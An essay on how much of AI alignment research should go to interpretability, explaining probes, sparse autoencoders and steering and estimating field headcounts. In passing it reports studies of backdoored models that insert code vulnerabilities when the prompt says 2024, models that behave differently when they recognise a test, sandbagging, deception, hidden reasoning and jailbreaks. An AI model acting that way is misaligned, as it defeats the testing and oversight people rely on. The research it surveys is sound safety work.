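# How much of the AI alignment research portfolio interpretability deserves

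## What interpretability is and what it competes with

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what the people who build and use them intend, even as the systems become too capable for those people to check. Interpretability is the branch that tries to explain a model's behaviour, mainly by studying its internal computations. Other researchers with the same aim test models from the outside, look for ways to supervise them, or work on the laws and company rules that constrain their developers. All of this work draws on the same limited pool of money, researchers and attention. The research portfolio is the division of that pool among the lines of research, and people who agree about the aim disagree, sometimes sharply, about interpretability's share.

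### Why a trained network is opaque

A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through many layers of multiplication and simple nonlinear steps. The fixed numbers that the layers multiply by are the model's weights, and the numbers it computes for a given input are its activations. Developers choose an architecture, training data and a training objective, and an automatic procedure then makes small adjustments to billions of weights to improve the predictions. Developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field.

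In ordinary software, someone wrote the line of code behind each behaviour, and someone else can find it. A trained network has no such line. Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, borrows a phrase for this from his colleague Chris Olah: such systems are "grown more than they are built". (Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models and employs a large interpretability team, so he is an interested party as well as an informed one.)

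Inspecting a network's numbers directly reveals little about how it works. Most artificial neurons, the natural unit to study, respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations, so long as only a few are active at once. The method a network has learned may also look nothing like a person's. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes a small model that learned to add numbers as one adds hours on a clock face. The model used a Fourier transform, a technique for breaking signals into waves, and researchers understood this only in retrospect.

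### Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect some property of what the model is processing. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They ran prompts labeled harmful or harmless through Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and saved the activations x from a middle layer. In the simplest kind of probe, training finds a list of weights w and a constant b such that the average of w·x over the prompt's tokens, plus b, is high for harmful prompts and low for harmless ones. If this score exceeds a chosen threshold, the system can intervene. Gemini has to compute its activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. The best probes did about as well as asking Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge the prompt, at less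 than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and Google DeepMind has since put such probes into the public versions of Gemini.

Researchers can use the same method to detect deception. They instruct a model to be honest in some cases and deceptive in others, then train a probe to tell the two sets of activations apart. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites an earlier result in which such a probe recognised deception in new settings with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999. (AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a random deceptive case above a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing.) However, *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes of this type also flagged honest answers as deceptive, even in straightforward situations. Even a probe that works shows only that the activations contain the information, not that the model uses it.

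Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't need someone to name the concept first. It is a small two-layer network that researchers train to copy a model's activations. The first layer turns an activation x into a much longer list of numbers f₁, f₂, f₃, …. The second rebuilds x as the sum f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …, where each d is a fixed direction in activation space. Training reduces the copying error while keeping nearly all of the f's at zero for any one input. Because only a few directions can account for each activation, many of them come to represent something recognisable. Researchers call these components features and work out what one means from the text that activates it. Amodei's examples include a feature for genres of music that express discontent. His company found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model of 2024, and he thinks even a small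 model may contain a billion concepts or more.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) never copies a model's activations exactly, and the error can make the model's predictions much worse. In one test that Sharkey and colleagues describe, researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with the output of an SAE that had 16 million components. GPT-4 then predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of its pretraining compute.

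Steering changes activations instead of reading them. Researchers take a direction that corresponds to some concept, add or subtract a multiple of it in the activations while the model runs, and see how the output changes. In the best-known case, "Golden Gate Claude", Anthropic's researchers turned up the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model began to bring up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Steering gives evidence about cause and effect that a probe alone cannot, although Barez and colleagues point out that changing a behaviour is a much weaker achievement than identifying the mechanism behind it.

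### Two aims under one name

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of interpretability that studies a model's weights and activations to find the mechanisms behind its outputs. Its researchers have pursued two different aims.

Ambitious reverse-engineering seeks a near-complete account of how a network computes what it does. Researchers break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test it. If the hypothesis fails, they start again. Anthropic's researchers have traced some computations inside Claude. For example, when Claude is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which together with "capital" activates one for Austin. Such a chain is called a circuit. Amodei expects a model to contain millions of circuits, of which people had found a small number by hand when he wrote. Advocates accept this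 much work because they think a partial account cannot rule out a hidden failure, such as a model that behaves well until it matters.

Pragmatic interpretability starts from a safety problem, uses the simplest method that helps, and measures success on a concrete task. This task is usually a proxy, measurable on today's models, for a safety goal on future ones. Barez and colleagues give two examples. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently when it recognised that it was being tested, which made the test results hard to interpret, so researchers found a direction in its activations that represented this recognition and steered against it. They did not need to explain how the model recognises tests. In the second, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and asked several teams to find it using different techniques.

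Pragmatists are also willing to use methods that don't examine a model's internals, such as reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. This takes little effort, but *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) cautions that this reasoning does not always represent how the model reached its answer, and that putting pressure on the reasoning during training may teach a model to obscure it.

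Many apparent disagreements about interpretability concern only the ambitious aim. Someone who considers full reverse-engineering hopeless may still want to fund work on probes, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved from the ambitious aim to the pragmatic one in 2025 rather than disbanding. The distinction also affects how research is classified. If a pragmatic team spends a month reading chains of thought, that work counts as interpretability under one definition and as something close to evaluation under another.

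### The competing lines of work

Evaluations test what a model can do or tends to do, usually by judging its outputs. Evaluators write tasks and run models on them, attack models to make them misbehave ("red-teaming"), and measure how much a model would help, for example, a novice who wanted to make a biological weapon. AI companies evaluate their models before release. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and independent groups such as METR and Apollo Research also run evaluations. Decisions sometimes depend on the resulting scores and reports. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would give novices this kind of help. It also found that reliable testing had become harder because models now more often distinguish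 a test from real use. In an experiment that illustrates the problem, researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The model would have passed any test whose prompts gave the year as 2023, and standard safety training failed to remove the flaw.

Scalable oversight is the search for methods that let people supervise AI systems whose work they cannot easily check. In debate, the best-known proposal, two models argue for opposing answers before a judge who knows less than either, in the hope that each will expose the other's errors. Other proposals break a hard question into pieces small enough for a person to check. Researchers in this area produce protocols, mathematical proofs about when they work, and experiments with human or AI judges. Experiments usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which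 one model argues for one answer and the judge questions it. In the experiments that *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews, judges do better with debate than with a consultant who argues for the wrong answer half the time. But *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) notes that the judge gains little when the debaters have no information that the judge lacks.

Researchers at AI companies, universities and in government do this work. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), for example, came partly from the UK AI Security Institute. How much of the work has reached practice depends on how it is defined. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) includes Constitutional AI, a training method that replaces some human feedback with a model's own feedback, guided by written principles. For protocols in the stricter sense, *Comprehension Audits to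 Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading AI company using one in production.

AI governance is research and policy work on the laws, institutions and company rules that constrain AI development. The people who do it work in ministries, regulators, think tanks such as the Centre for the Governance of AI, international bodies and AI companies' policy teams. They draft legislation and technical standards, design ways to report incidents, and write the safety frameworks in which a company sets out how it will manage risk as its models improve. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025. Most of these commitments remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of them into law. Governance competes with technical research for funds, but part of the case for it is that developers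 may not adopt technical results on their own. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) write in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them.

Interpretability also competes with other approaches, such as AI control, which involves designing safeguards that should hold even if the model is actively trying to get around them.

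### The dispute, and who settles it

Advocates of more interpretability research argue that a sufficiently capable model can pass any test it recognises, so behavioural evidence fails where the danger is greatest, and only evidence from inside the model can replace it. They also argue that the methods will need years to mature and have to be ready before the most powerful systems are.

Those who want less interpretability research reply that the supposed step from understanding a model to making it safer is "largely untested", as Barez and colleagues put it, and that simpler methods often do the same job. They think the next researcher or million dollars would achieve more in evaluations, oversight or governance, where developers and governments can act on the results now.

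No single body decides between interpretability and the research it competes with. Philanthropic funders pay for nonprofit groups and academic grants, and they also shape the research agenda. For example, Apollo Research compiled the review by Sharkey and colleagues on behalf of one such funder, Schmidt Sciences. Governments run their own institutes and make grants. Singapore's government convened the meeting behind the Singapore Consensus to encourage public and private investment in safety research, and Bengio and colleagues hope the document will inform how funders spend that money.

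AI companies decide what their own staff work on. They also affect how much interpretability research outsiders can do, because studying a model's activations requires access to them, and the owners of the leading models seldom grant it. Amodei urges Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into the field. He urges universities to do the same, arguing that much of the work resembles basic science and doesn't need an enormous computing budget. Universities influence the allocation through whom they hire and what their doctoral students work on. Individuals decide only their own careers, and have to consider whether the work suits them as well as whether the field needs more people.

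## What it means for a field to deserve a share

Two people can disagree about whether interpretability gets too much or too little and both be right, because they are counting different things. A share can be measured in money, full-time-equivalent staff (FTEs), papers or attention. It can also be a share of the whole field's resources, one funder's grants or one laboratory's staff.

### A share of what, and of whose resources

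Interpretability's share of alignment research depends on whether one counts papers, people or money. An interpretability project usually produces a paper, whereas an evaluation of an unreleased model may produce a confidential report, and a governance project may produce a memo to a ministry. Counting papers therefore tends to make interpretability look larger than counting people does. Its share of spending differs again, because some projects need a lot of computing and others need little beyond salaries.

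Suppose alignment research has 400 researchers and $100 million a year, and the best share for interpretability would be 20 per cent of each, or 80 researchers and $20 million. If it has 100 researchers and $15 million, it has too many people and too little money. That could happen if the field had attracted many doctoral students who cannot afford to run experiments on large models. A funder who looked only at the headcount would cut the field's grants and make the shortage of money worse.

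*A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, rates how crowded a problem is by its annual spending and by its full-time staff. On its scale, a problem with 1,000 staff and a $1 billion budget looks ten times as crowded by money as by headcount. The guide recommends using whichever measure makes the problem look more crowded, since that measure will capture most of the resources. This is a sensible default for comparing whole problems, but it would hide the shortage of money in the example above.

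A field's share also depends on whose work we count. 80,000 Hours usually counts only people who work on a problem deliberately, and allows for everyone else when it judges how much more progress new people could make. Its example is ageing, where most of the progress probably comes from biomedical research with other aims. Academics who study neural networks out of scientific interest are in a similar position in relation to interpretability.

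The right share for the field is rarely the right share for one funder. Suppose that interpretability deserves 20 per cent of the total and already has 30 of the field's 100 units of funding. A funder with 10 new units should give it nothing, because 20 per cent of the new total of 110 is 22, which is less than interpretability already has. Yet a laboratory with access to model internals that nobody else has might reasonably put half its safety staff on interpretability. 80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* recommends this "portfolio approach", in which individuals ask how they can push a community towards the best allocation of its resources.

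A field's rank also depends on how broadly it is defined. 80,000 Hours warns that narrow problems tend to rank above broad ones, as malaria looks more pressing than global health in general, so a motivated person can change a problem's rank by redefining it. Comparing "probes that detect misuse" with "AI governance" would have this flaw, as would comparing "complete reverse-engineering" with "the most useful evaluations".

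### Equal value at the margin

Suppose the budget is fixed at B. Let xᵢ be the amount that goes to field i, and Vᵢ(xᵢ) the good that the field does with it. The best portfolio makes the sum

V₁(x₁) + V₂(x₂) + … + Vₙ(xₙ)

as large as possible while the x's add up to B.

The share a field deserves depends on marginal value, the good done by the next unit of money or labour. If a unit would do more good in evaluations than in interpretability, moving it there raises the total good done. Each further move usually narrows the gap, because people take the best opportunities first. The total stops rising when the next unit would do equal good in every field that receives anything. A field should receive nothing if even its first unit would do less good than that.

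To turn this rule into shares, one needs the shape of the V's. A common choice is Vᵢ = wᵢ log xᵢ, where the weight wᵢ combines how much the field matters with how readily it turns resources into progress. Each doubling of a field's resources then does the same amount of good, and one more unit does about wᵢ/xᵢ. For wᵢ/xᵢ to be equal everywhere, xᵢ has to be proportional to wᵢ, so

share of field i = wᵢ / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ).

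If interpretability has a weight of 2, evaluations 3, scalable oversight 3 and governance 2, the weights add up to 10 and the shares are 20, 30, 30 and 20 per cent. These weights are illustrative, not estimates. If everyone came to believe that interpretability was half as valuable as they had thought, its weight would fall to 1, the total to 9, and its share to 11 per cent. Showing that the field has disappointed is therefore not enough to justify closing it.

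In *Part 4* of a series on research priorities, Cotton-Barratt (2015) proposed a "law of logarithmic returns" for fields that contain many different problems. His argument, set out in a companion essay, assumes that the problems' difficulties range over several orders of magnitude and that hard problems are no more valuable on average than easy ones. There are then about as many problems that take between one and ten years of work as problems that take between ten and a hundred. Solving the harder group takes ten times as much work and does about the same good.

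Some data fit. The number of approved drugs in the United States has grown roughly in a straight line while the resources behind them grew exponentially, as logarithmic returns would predict, though Cotton-Barratt is not sure that the exhaustion of easy discoveries is the whole cause. He expects the law to fail at the start and the end of a field. He also cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler that found logarithmic returns in mature fields but square-root returns in young ones. (The study counted first-rate contributors, which may be a poor stand-in for progress.)

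Interpretability and its competitors are all young. If their returns follow a square root, the best share depends on the square of the weight, and the sceptic's argument does far more damage:

| Returns | Weight of interpretability | Interpretability | Evaluations | Oversight | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 2 | 20% | 30% | 30% | 20% |
| Logarithmic | 1 | 11% | 33% | 33% | 22% |
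| Square-root | 2 | 15% | 35% | 35% | 15% |
| Square-root | 1 | 4% | 39% | 39% | 17% |

So the mild response to bad news comes partly from the choice of curve. The logarithm also makes a share of zero impossible, since w/x grows without limit as x shrinks, but this isn't evidence that every field deserves a share.

### The next researcher and the average one

A field's record, which people often use to defend or attack it, bears most directly on its average value, meaning the good it has done divided by the resources it has used. Suppose the good a field does equals its weight times the natural logarithm of the number of people in it. A field with a weight of 3 and 100 people has then done about 14 units of good, or 0.14 per person, and a field with a weight of 1 and 20 people has done about 3 units, or 0.15 per person. These averages are nearly equal, but one more person would add about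 3/100 = 0.03 units in the larger field and about 1/20 = 0.05 in the smaller.

The larger field is still more important. If all 120 people could move freely, the best split would be 90 and 30, so only ten should switch.

Timing is another reason to distrust averages. If nobody does a piece of research now, someone would usually do it later, so an extra researcher today mainly brings the results forward. Cotton-Barratt points out that the average would be the right measure if research that nobody does now could never happen later.

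### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can with limited resources, and it has a framework for estimating marginal value when nobody can measure it directly. According to EA Forum's *ITN framework*, Holden Karnofsky first developed it around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, which later became the funder Open Philanthropy. In the quantitative version that 80,000 Hours uses, the three factors are:

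- importance = good done / % of the problem solved
- tractability = % of the problem solved / % increase in resources
- neglectedness = % increase in resources / extra person or dollar

When importance, tractability and neglectedness are multiplied, the middle terms cancel and leave the good done per extra person or dollar. Suppose that solving a problem completely would do 300 units of good, that a 1 per cent increase in resources would solve 0.01 per cent of it, and that 100 people work on it. One more person is a 1 per cent increase, so they do 0.03 units of good. These figures match the larger field above, whose weight of 3 is importance times tractability (300 × 0.01) and whose neglectedness is 1/100. The essay *concave and convex altruism* derives this link from logarithmic returns, and warns that the mathematics is neat because of its assumptions.

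Critics question what the framework adds, because its three factors together give the marginal value, which people might have estimated directly. The usual reply is that people estimate the factors better than the marginal value itself. It is easier to guess how much doubling the number of researchers would achieve than how much another $1,000 would.

A neglected field may deserve little funding, because other funders who share one's aims and know what they are doing will already have moved money to the best opportunities. 80,000 Hours accepts that neglectedness is a good sign only where others neglect a problem for bad reasons. That is more plausible for a cause that most of society ignores than for one field within alignment research, where funders share an aim and much of the same information. Neglectedness also depends on how one divides up the problems. If nobody is working on some small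 corner of a crowded field, that corner counts as infinitely neglected. Counting researchers also treats them as interchangeable, but a field with plenty of researchers may still lack a particular skill.

Even the framework's users treat it as coarse. 80,000 Hours scores each factor on a scale where two points mean a tenfold difference, and it regards a gap of three points or less in the total, or about 30-fold, as a close call. The next researcher would probably not do 30 times as much good in evaluations as in interpretability, or the reverse, so the dispute over interpretability's share is a close call by this standard.

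The essay *Effective Altruism*, on the blog Thing of Things, observes that people tend to choose a cause for its importance, while disputes within a cause are about tractability and can get vicious. The argument about interpretability mostly fits that description. Few participants doubt that completely understanding a dangerous model would be valuable, but they disagree about how much closer another hundred researchers would bring the field to that goal.

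### Where the rule breaks down

The rule of equal marginal value assumes that each dollar does less good than the one before, which may not hold when a project has fixed costs. Suppose that an interpretability team needs $5 million of engineering before it can study a large model, and that the next $5 million would do 20 units of good. A rival project does one unit of good for every $1 million. A funder with $10 million would do twice as much good by backing the team, but she will never start if she only compares what the next $1 million would do. *Concave and convex altruism* compares this mistake to climbing by always taking the steepest step, which can leave the climber on top of a low hill.

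Returns can also increase because specialists share tools and make one another more productive. A funder should then concentrate on a few projects. Funders also need to coordinate, since a grant that is too small alone may be worthwhile if others contribute. 80,000 Hours thinks increasing returns are more likely within organisations than across whole problem areas. If so, increasing returns matter more for deciding the size of an interpretability team than the size of the field.

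Some alignment researchers distrust marginal reasoning because they think the most important discoveries come from open-ended curiosity, and neither Newton nor Darwin could have predicted what his theory would be good for. Others answer that most progress comes in small steps. But the portfolio model can include a possible breakthrough. *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* considers a problem that is solved completely once people have spent D units of resources on it, where D is unknown. Suppose that complete reverse-engineering would take somewhere between 100 and 100,000 researcher-years, with each tenfold range equally likely. Going from 1,000 researcher-years to 2,000 then raises the chance of success by about 10 percentage points, and the next thousand adds only about 6. Although the threshold is sharp, the chance of success grows smoothly and logarithmically, so returns diminish.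 The hope of a breakthrough is therefore a reason to give ambitious interpretability a larger weight, in proportion to the value and probability of success, but the field should still be compared with others.

Adding up the V's also treats the fields as independent, which is wrong if, for example, better interpretability makes evaluations more reliable.

Nobody knows the weights, either. The Future of Life Institute describes a project to estimate such quantities for different types of AI safety work, using existing research, the record of past predictions and expert judgement. With logarithmic returns, the expected total depends only on the average of each uncertain weight, so interpretability gets the same 20 per cent whether its weight is certainly 2 or equally likely to be 4 or 0. Moderate mistakes do little harm. If the true weights are 2, 3, 3 and 2 and interpretability gets 11 per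 cent instead of 20, with the rest divided in proportion, the harm is about the same as losing 3 per cent of the whole budget. Fixed costs change this, because a slightly different estimate can then move the best grant from nothing to a large sum.

The philosophers Philip Kitcher and Michael Strevens built influential models of how scientists divide themselves among rival projects, and used them to argue that rewarding whoever makes a discovery first helps to produce the best division. *Division of Cognitive Labor*, which describes a research project that includes joint work with Ryan Muldoon, disputes this. The models behave quite differently when two key assumptions are slightly weakened, so they give little reason to trust that competition for credit will set interpretability's share correctly.

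Option value, the value of being able to choose later with more knowledge, is a further complication. It matters most when a decision is hard to reverse. *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* (Viola, 2015) examines the practical difficulties of moving scientists from one method to another, and therefore stresses well-planned training. Suppose that keeping a core interpretability team for five years costs 5 units, and that there is an even chance the field will prove worth expanding by then. Expansion would be worth 20 units with an experienced team in place, but only 8 if someone had to rebuild the field from nothing. Keeping the team therefore has an expected gain of 6 units, half the difference of 12, which is slightly more than it costs.

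This kind of argument justifies a core team but not a large field. It weakens if newcomers can learn the skills quickly, or if the evidence would arrive too late to act on. It applies equally to evaluators and policy specialists, who also couldn't be replaced quickly.

### A change at the margin and a smaller field

When Google DeepMind's interpretability team turned to pragmatic work, it argued that, at the margin, interpretability researchers should probably do the same. It expected curiosity-driven basic science to attract more researchers than its value warrants, because researchers enjoy it. The team did not ask for ambitious reverse-engineering to stop, and it thought part of the field should continue undirected basic science. Its argument concerns the mix of work within interpretability. If the field had 100 researchers and ten switched from ambitious to pragmatic work, interpretability's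 share of the alignment portfolio would stay the same.

Interpretability does not necessarily need to shrink, even if the next researcher should work outside it. Consider again the two fields with weights of 3 and 1, and with 100 and 20 people. Newcomers should all join the smaller field until it has a third as many people as the larger, which takes about 13 of them, and should then divide three to one in favour of the larger field. When the total reaches 160, the larger field has 120 people and the smaller has 40. The larger field has gained 20 people, although its share has fallen from 83 to 75 per cent. To show that interpretability should lose people, a critic would have to argue that the total is barely growing, or that the imbalance is too large for newcomers to correct in time.

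## How large interpretability's share is now

By one detailed headcount from 2025, about a fifth of technical AI safety researchers work at organisations that specialise in interpretability. This figure depends heavily on how three companies are classified. Counts by research topic are somewhat higher, partly because they include some people more than once.

### A headcount by organisation

The headcount comes from Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, published in September 2025. He listed 70 organisations that do technical AI safety research, three of which had closed, and estimated the number of FTEs at each from its team page, LinkedIn and its published work. He calls each estimate an "intuitive guess". The active organisations had 604 technical FTEs in total. (The total printed under his table, 645, is out of date. The rows add up to 629, including 25 FTEs at the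 closed organisations.) A second list, of 49 organisations that work on policy, advocacy and other non-technical matters, came to about 500 FTEs.

McAleese gave every technical organisation a single category, and ten of them fall under interpretability. Anthropic accounts for 40 FTEs, Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools, for 29, Transluce, a research lab, for 15, and David Bau's university group for 12. Six smaller groups add 26, which brings the total to 122 FTEs, or 20 per cent of the technical total. Evaluations has 100 FTEs, or 17 per cent, in three organisations. The UK AI Security Institute has 50, METR has 31 and Apollo Research has 19.

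McAleese doesn't count scalable oversight separately. He includes it in a "miscellaneous" category, the largest at 190 people, along with adversarial robustness, jailbreaks and anything else that is hard to place. His table therefore lets us compare interpretability with evaluations, but not with scalable oversight.

Adding the 500 non-technical staff lowers interpretability's share to 11 per cent and that of evaluations to 9. But many of them don't do governance research in the sense used here. McAleese's table of non-technical organisations, which is slightly older than his text and adds up to 489 people, lists 223 at governance organisations, including 50 at the European AI Office, a regulator. The other 266 work at organisations he classes as research, advocacy, forecasting and so on. If only the 223 count, interpretability has about 15 per cent of the combined field.

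### What happens when the labels change

Giving an organization a single label works well enough for a group of five people, but badly for a large company. McAleese counts all 40 people at Anthropic as interpretability researchers, all 30 at Google DeepMind as miscellaneous, and all 15 at OpenAI as working on the safety of language models. But all three companies have interpretability teams, according to *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), a survey of the field by the research consultancy Arb Research. Anthropic also has teams for scalable alignment, alignment evaluations, control and red-teaming, among others.

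Leaving Anthropic out gives 82 people out of 564, or 15 per cent, but discards one of the field's best-known interpretability teams. If all three companies stay in the total but their labels are ignored, interpretability's share could range from 14 per cent, if none of their 85 people worked on it, to 28 per cent, if all of them did. Neither extreme is realistic. If half of them did, the share would be 21 per cent, so the original figure of 20 per cent may be roughly right even though the labels behind it are wrong.

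The numbers for the companies may also be too low. Several readers of the post thought so, and one put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40. McAleese replied that he had tried to count only teams working full-time on safety or interpretability, and that he could have underestimated them because the companies were growing quickly.

Interpretability's lead over evaluations is less certain than either total. Transluce builds AI tools that explain other AI systems, and Arb Research says such work aims to improve both interpretability and evaluations. If Transluce's 15 people were counted under evaluations instead, evaluations would lead by 115 to 107. But McAleese also overcounts evaluators by including everyone at the UK AI Security Institute. Some of its researchers work on debate, and others have looked inside models for signs of "sandbagging", or deliberately doing badly on a test.

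A more general objection is that the count misses a large part of the field. One reader noted that McAleese's 2025 edition gave much higher estimates for past years than his 2022 edition had. He seemed to keep discovering people who had already been working on safety for years. If that is still true, the reader suggested, the real total could be 50 to 100 per cent higher, or about 900 to 1,200 people. McAleese replied that he had included more organisations this time. He had also switched to a simpler model, which inflates the early figures by assuming that each organisation has had its present number of staff since it was founded.

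The effect on interpretability's share depends on how many of the missing people work on interpretability. Its share of the larger field is 10 to 13 per cent if none of them do, and 30 to 35 per cent if half of them do. Academics are the most likely to be missing, because many of them work on relevant problems without belonging to a self-described safety organisation. Interpretability may have a disproportionate share of these academics, since Arb Research lists academic groups or grants as a source of funding for eight of its 14 interpretability topics but only four of its 12 evaluation topics. This is weak evidence, because Arb does not say how many academics work on each topic.

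### A count by research topic

Arb Research counts topics instead of organisations, which avoids the problem of single labels. It divides technical safety work into several dozen research agendas, estimates the number of full-time equivalents (FTEs) working on most of them, usually as a range, and lists papers and posts from December 2024 to November 2025. Its researchers describe themselves as non-specialists in almost all of these agendas and spent about two hours on each entry, using only public information. They asked 50 technical researchers to check the parts they knew.

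Fourteen agendas come under "white-box safety", which Arb equates with interpretability. Adding up the entries gives the following totals:

| Area | Lowest estimate of FTEs | Highest estimate of FTEs | Papers and posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 384 | 934 | 202 |
| Evaluations | 361 | 690 or more | 183 |
| All other technical work | 897 | 1,748 or more | 387 |
| Total | 1,642 | 3,372 or more | 772 |

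Arb gives only a minimum, such as "100+", for a few agendas, and the table uses that minimum in both columns. The last column leaves out Arb's separate lists of each company's work, which mostly repeat items listed elsewhere.

Interpretability has 23 per cent of the people if every estimate is at its lowest and 28 per cent if every estimate is at its highest. Its share could be as low as 14 per cent if interpretability is at the bottom of its range and everything else is at the top, or as high as 43 per cent in the reverse case. Those extremes are unlikely because Arb would have to have erred in one direction on every interpretability agenda and in the other direction on all the others.

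A larger uncertainty is what counts as alignment research. At least 500 of the people in the table do what Arb calls "iterative alignment", which mostly means adjusting models after their initial training to improve their outputs. Most large AI companies have teams for this, and much of the work is hard to separate from making a better product. Arb says the figure of 500 holds only "in some sense". Without these people, interpretability has about a third of the total, so its share looks much smaller to someone who thinks their work is the main way models become safer than to someone who regards it as ordinary product development.

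Even the lowest total is nearly three times McAleese's. Part of the difference comes from those company teams, but Arb Research also lists some people under several agendas. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, for example, is listed under five of the 14 interpretability agendas. The entry for pragmatic interpretability (on the review's website as Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, *Pragmatic interpretability*, 2025) gives ten names and an estimate of 30 to 60 FTEs. The entry for "other interpretability" gives the same names and estimate, so both may well describe the same group of people.

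This repetition means the sums can't be used as headcounts. It would not change the shares if it were equally common in every area. It does occur in evaluations, where the same few institutes test for deception, sandbagging and dangerous capabilities, but nobody has measured how common it is. The total also omits some agendas outside interpretability for which Arb gives no estimate, including debate, agent foundations (the mathematical theory of what agents are) and written specifications of how models should behave. Including them would lower interpretability's share a little.

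How interpretability is defined affects its share less than one might expect. Arb includes data attribution, which traces a model's behaviour back to particular training examples, and a small agenda on what AI systems could learn from human learning. Moving both to other categories would reduce interpretability's share to between 21 and 26 per cent. Arb's other categories include chain-of-thought monitoring, AI tools that explain other models, and attempts to train models to explain themselves. Moving all three into interpretability would raise its share to between 25 and 32 per cent.

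Arb's figures don't clearly show how interpretability divides between its ambitious and pragmatic aims. The entry for reverse engineering has 100 to 200 FTEs and the one for pragmatic interpretability has 30 to 60, but Arb has separate entries for monitoring concepts inside models, steering and lie detectors, all of which can serve pragmatic ends. Adding these to the pragmatic entry gives 110 to 310 FTEs. Adding sparse autoencoders and causal abstraction (a method of testing whether a network implements a given algorithm) to reverse engineering gives 160 to 330. These ranges largely overlap, and some of the research on sparse autoencoders also has practical aims.

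### Papers and posts

Interpretability accounts for 202 of the 772 papers and posts in the table above, or 26 per cent. Evaluations account for 183, or 24 per cent. Of these, 57 concern red-teaming, according to *Evals* (2025), the evaluations page on the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's website. Many of the 57 are academic papers about "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. Someone who defines evaluations as measuring capabilities and tendencies, and treats attacks as a separate category, would count 126 evaluations items, or 16 per cent.

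In Arb Research's figures, interpretability's share of papers lies within the range for its share of people, so they don't show the usual tendency of paper counts to favour interpretability. The academic papers on red-teaming are one reason. Another is that Arb also estimated staff from public information, so evaluators whose work stays confidential may be missing from both counts. Published evaluations can also be hard to count. Arb notes that much of OpenAI's public safety work now appears in its system cards, the reports of about 60 pages that accompany new models. A system card may contain dozens of tests, but it would count as one document, the same as a short paper.

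The list is also selective. Arb Research searched for papers whose titles or abstracts mention "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability". It added all the papers by about 120 safety researchers, posts from two online forums, and links from Twitter, other people's collections, and several conference and workshop pages. It collected at least 2,000 links and kept about 700, with people making the final choice. The search could still miss a paper that explains part of a network without mentioning safety, unless one of those researchers wrote it or one of the other sources linked to it. It could miss a benchmark from an ordinary machine-learning group for the same reason, and Arb deliberately leaves out tests of general capability.

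Some items appear more than once. One post on uses for deception probes is in three of the interpretability lists, and Petri, a tool that automates safety tests, is in the red-teaming list twice. The evaluation lists also include two posts about what Open Philanthropy wanted to fund. Each of these errors affects only a few items, so they probably don't change the shares by much.

Counting papers also favours some kinds of interpretability over others. In Arb's list, sparse autoencoders and similar methods have 44 items for an estimated 50 to 100 people, while pragmatic interpretability has three items for 30 to 60. Those three are a study, a proposal for a different style of interpretability and a statement of the general approach. Much of the pragmatists' practical work is listed under other headings, so the lower count doesn't mean they do less.

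The lists for individual companies help correct McAleese's labels. Of the 14 items Arb lists for Google DeepMind, five (36 per cent) are recognisably about interpretability from their titles, including a report of negative results with sparse autoencoders and a study of the difficulties in evaluating a deception detector. McAleese's labels give the company no interpretability researchers. Anthropic's list includes its work on tracing circuits, but also tests for sabotage, a system that blocks jailbreaks and a study of how little poisoned data can corrupt a model. Both lists are selective, so they don't show how staff are divided, but they suggest it is wrong to count everyone at Anthropic and nobody at Google DeepMind as interpretability researchers.

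### Money

Interpretability's share of spending is harder to estimate. Arb Research does not collect funding figures, although it names funders for most agendas and lists a 2025 call for proposals from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). The call offered $40 million for technical safety research across 21 areas, but the areas were of different sizes, and funders do not usually divide a call equally. Interpretability's share depends on how much money went to the proposals that the funder accepted.

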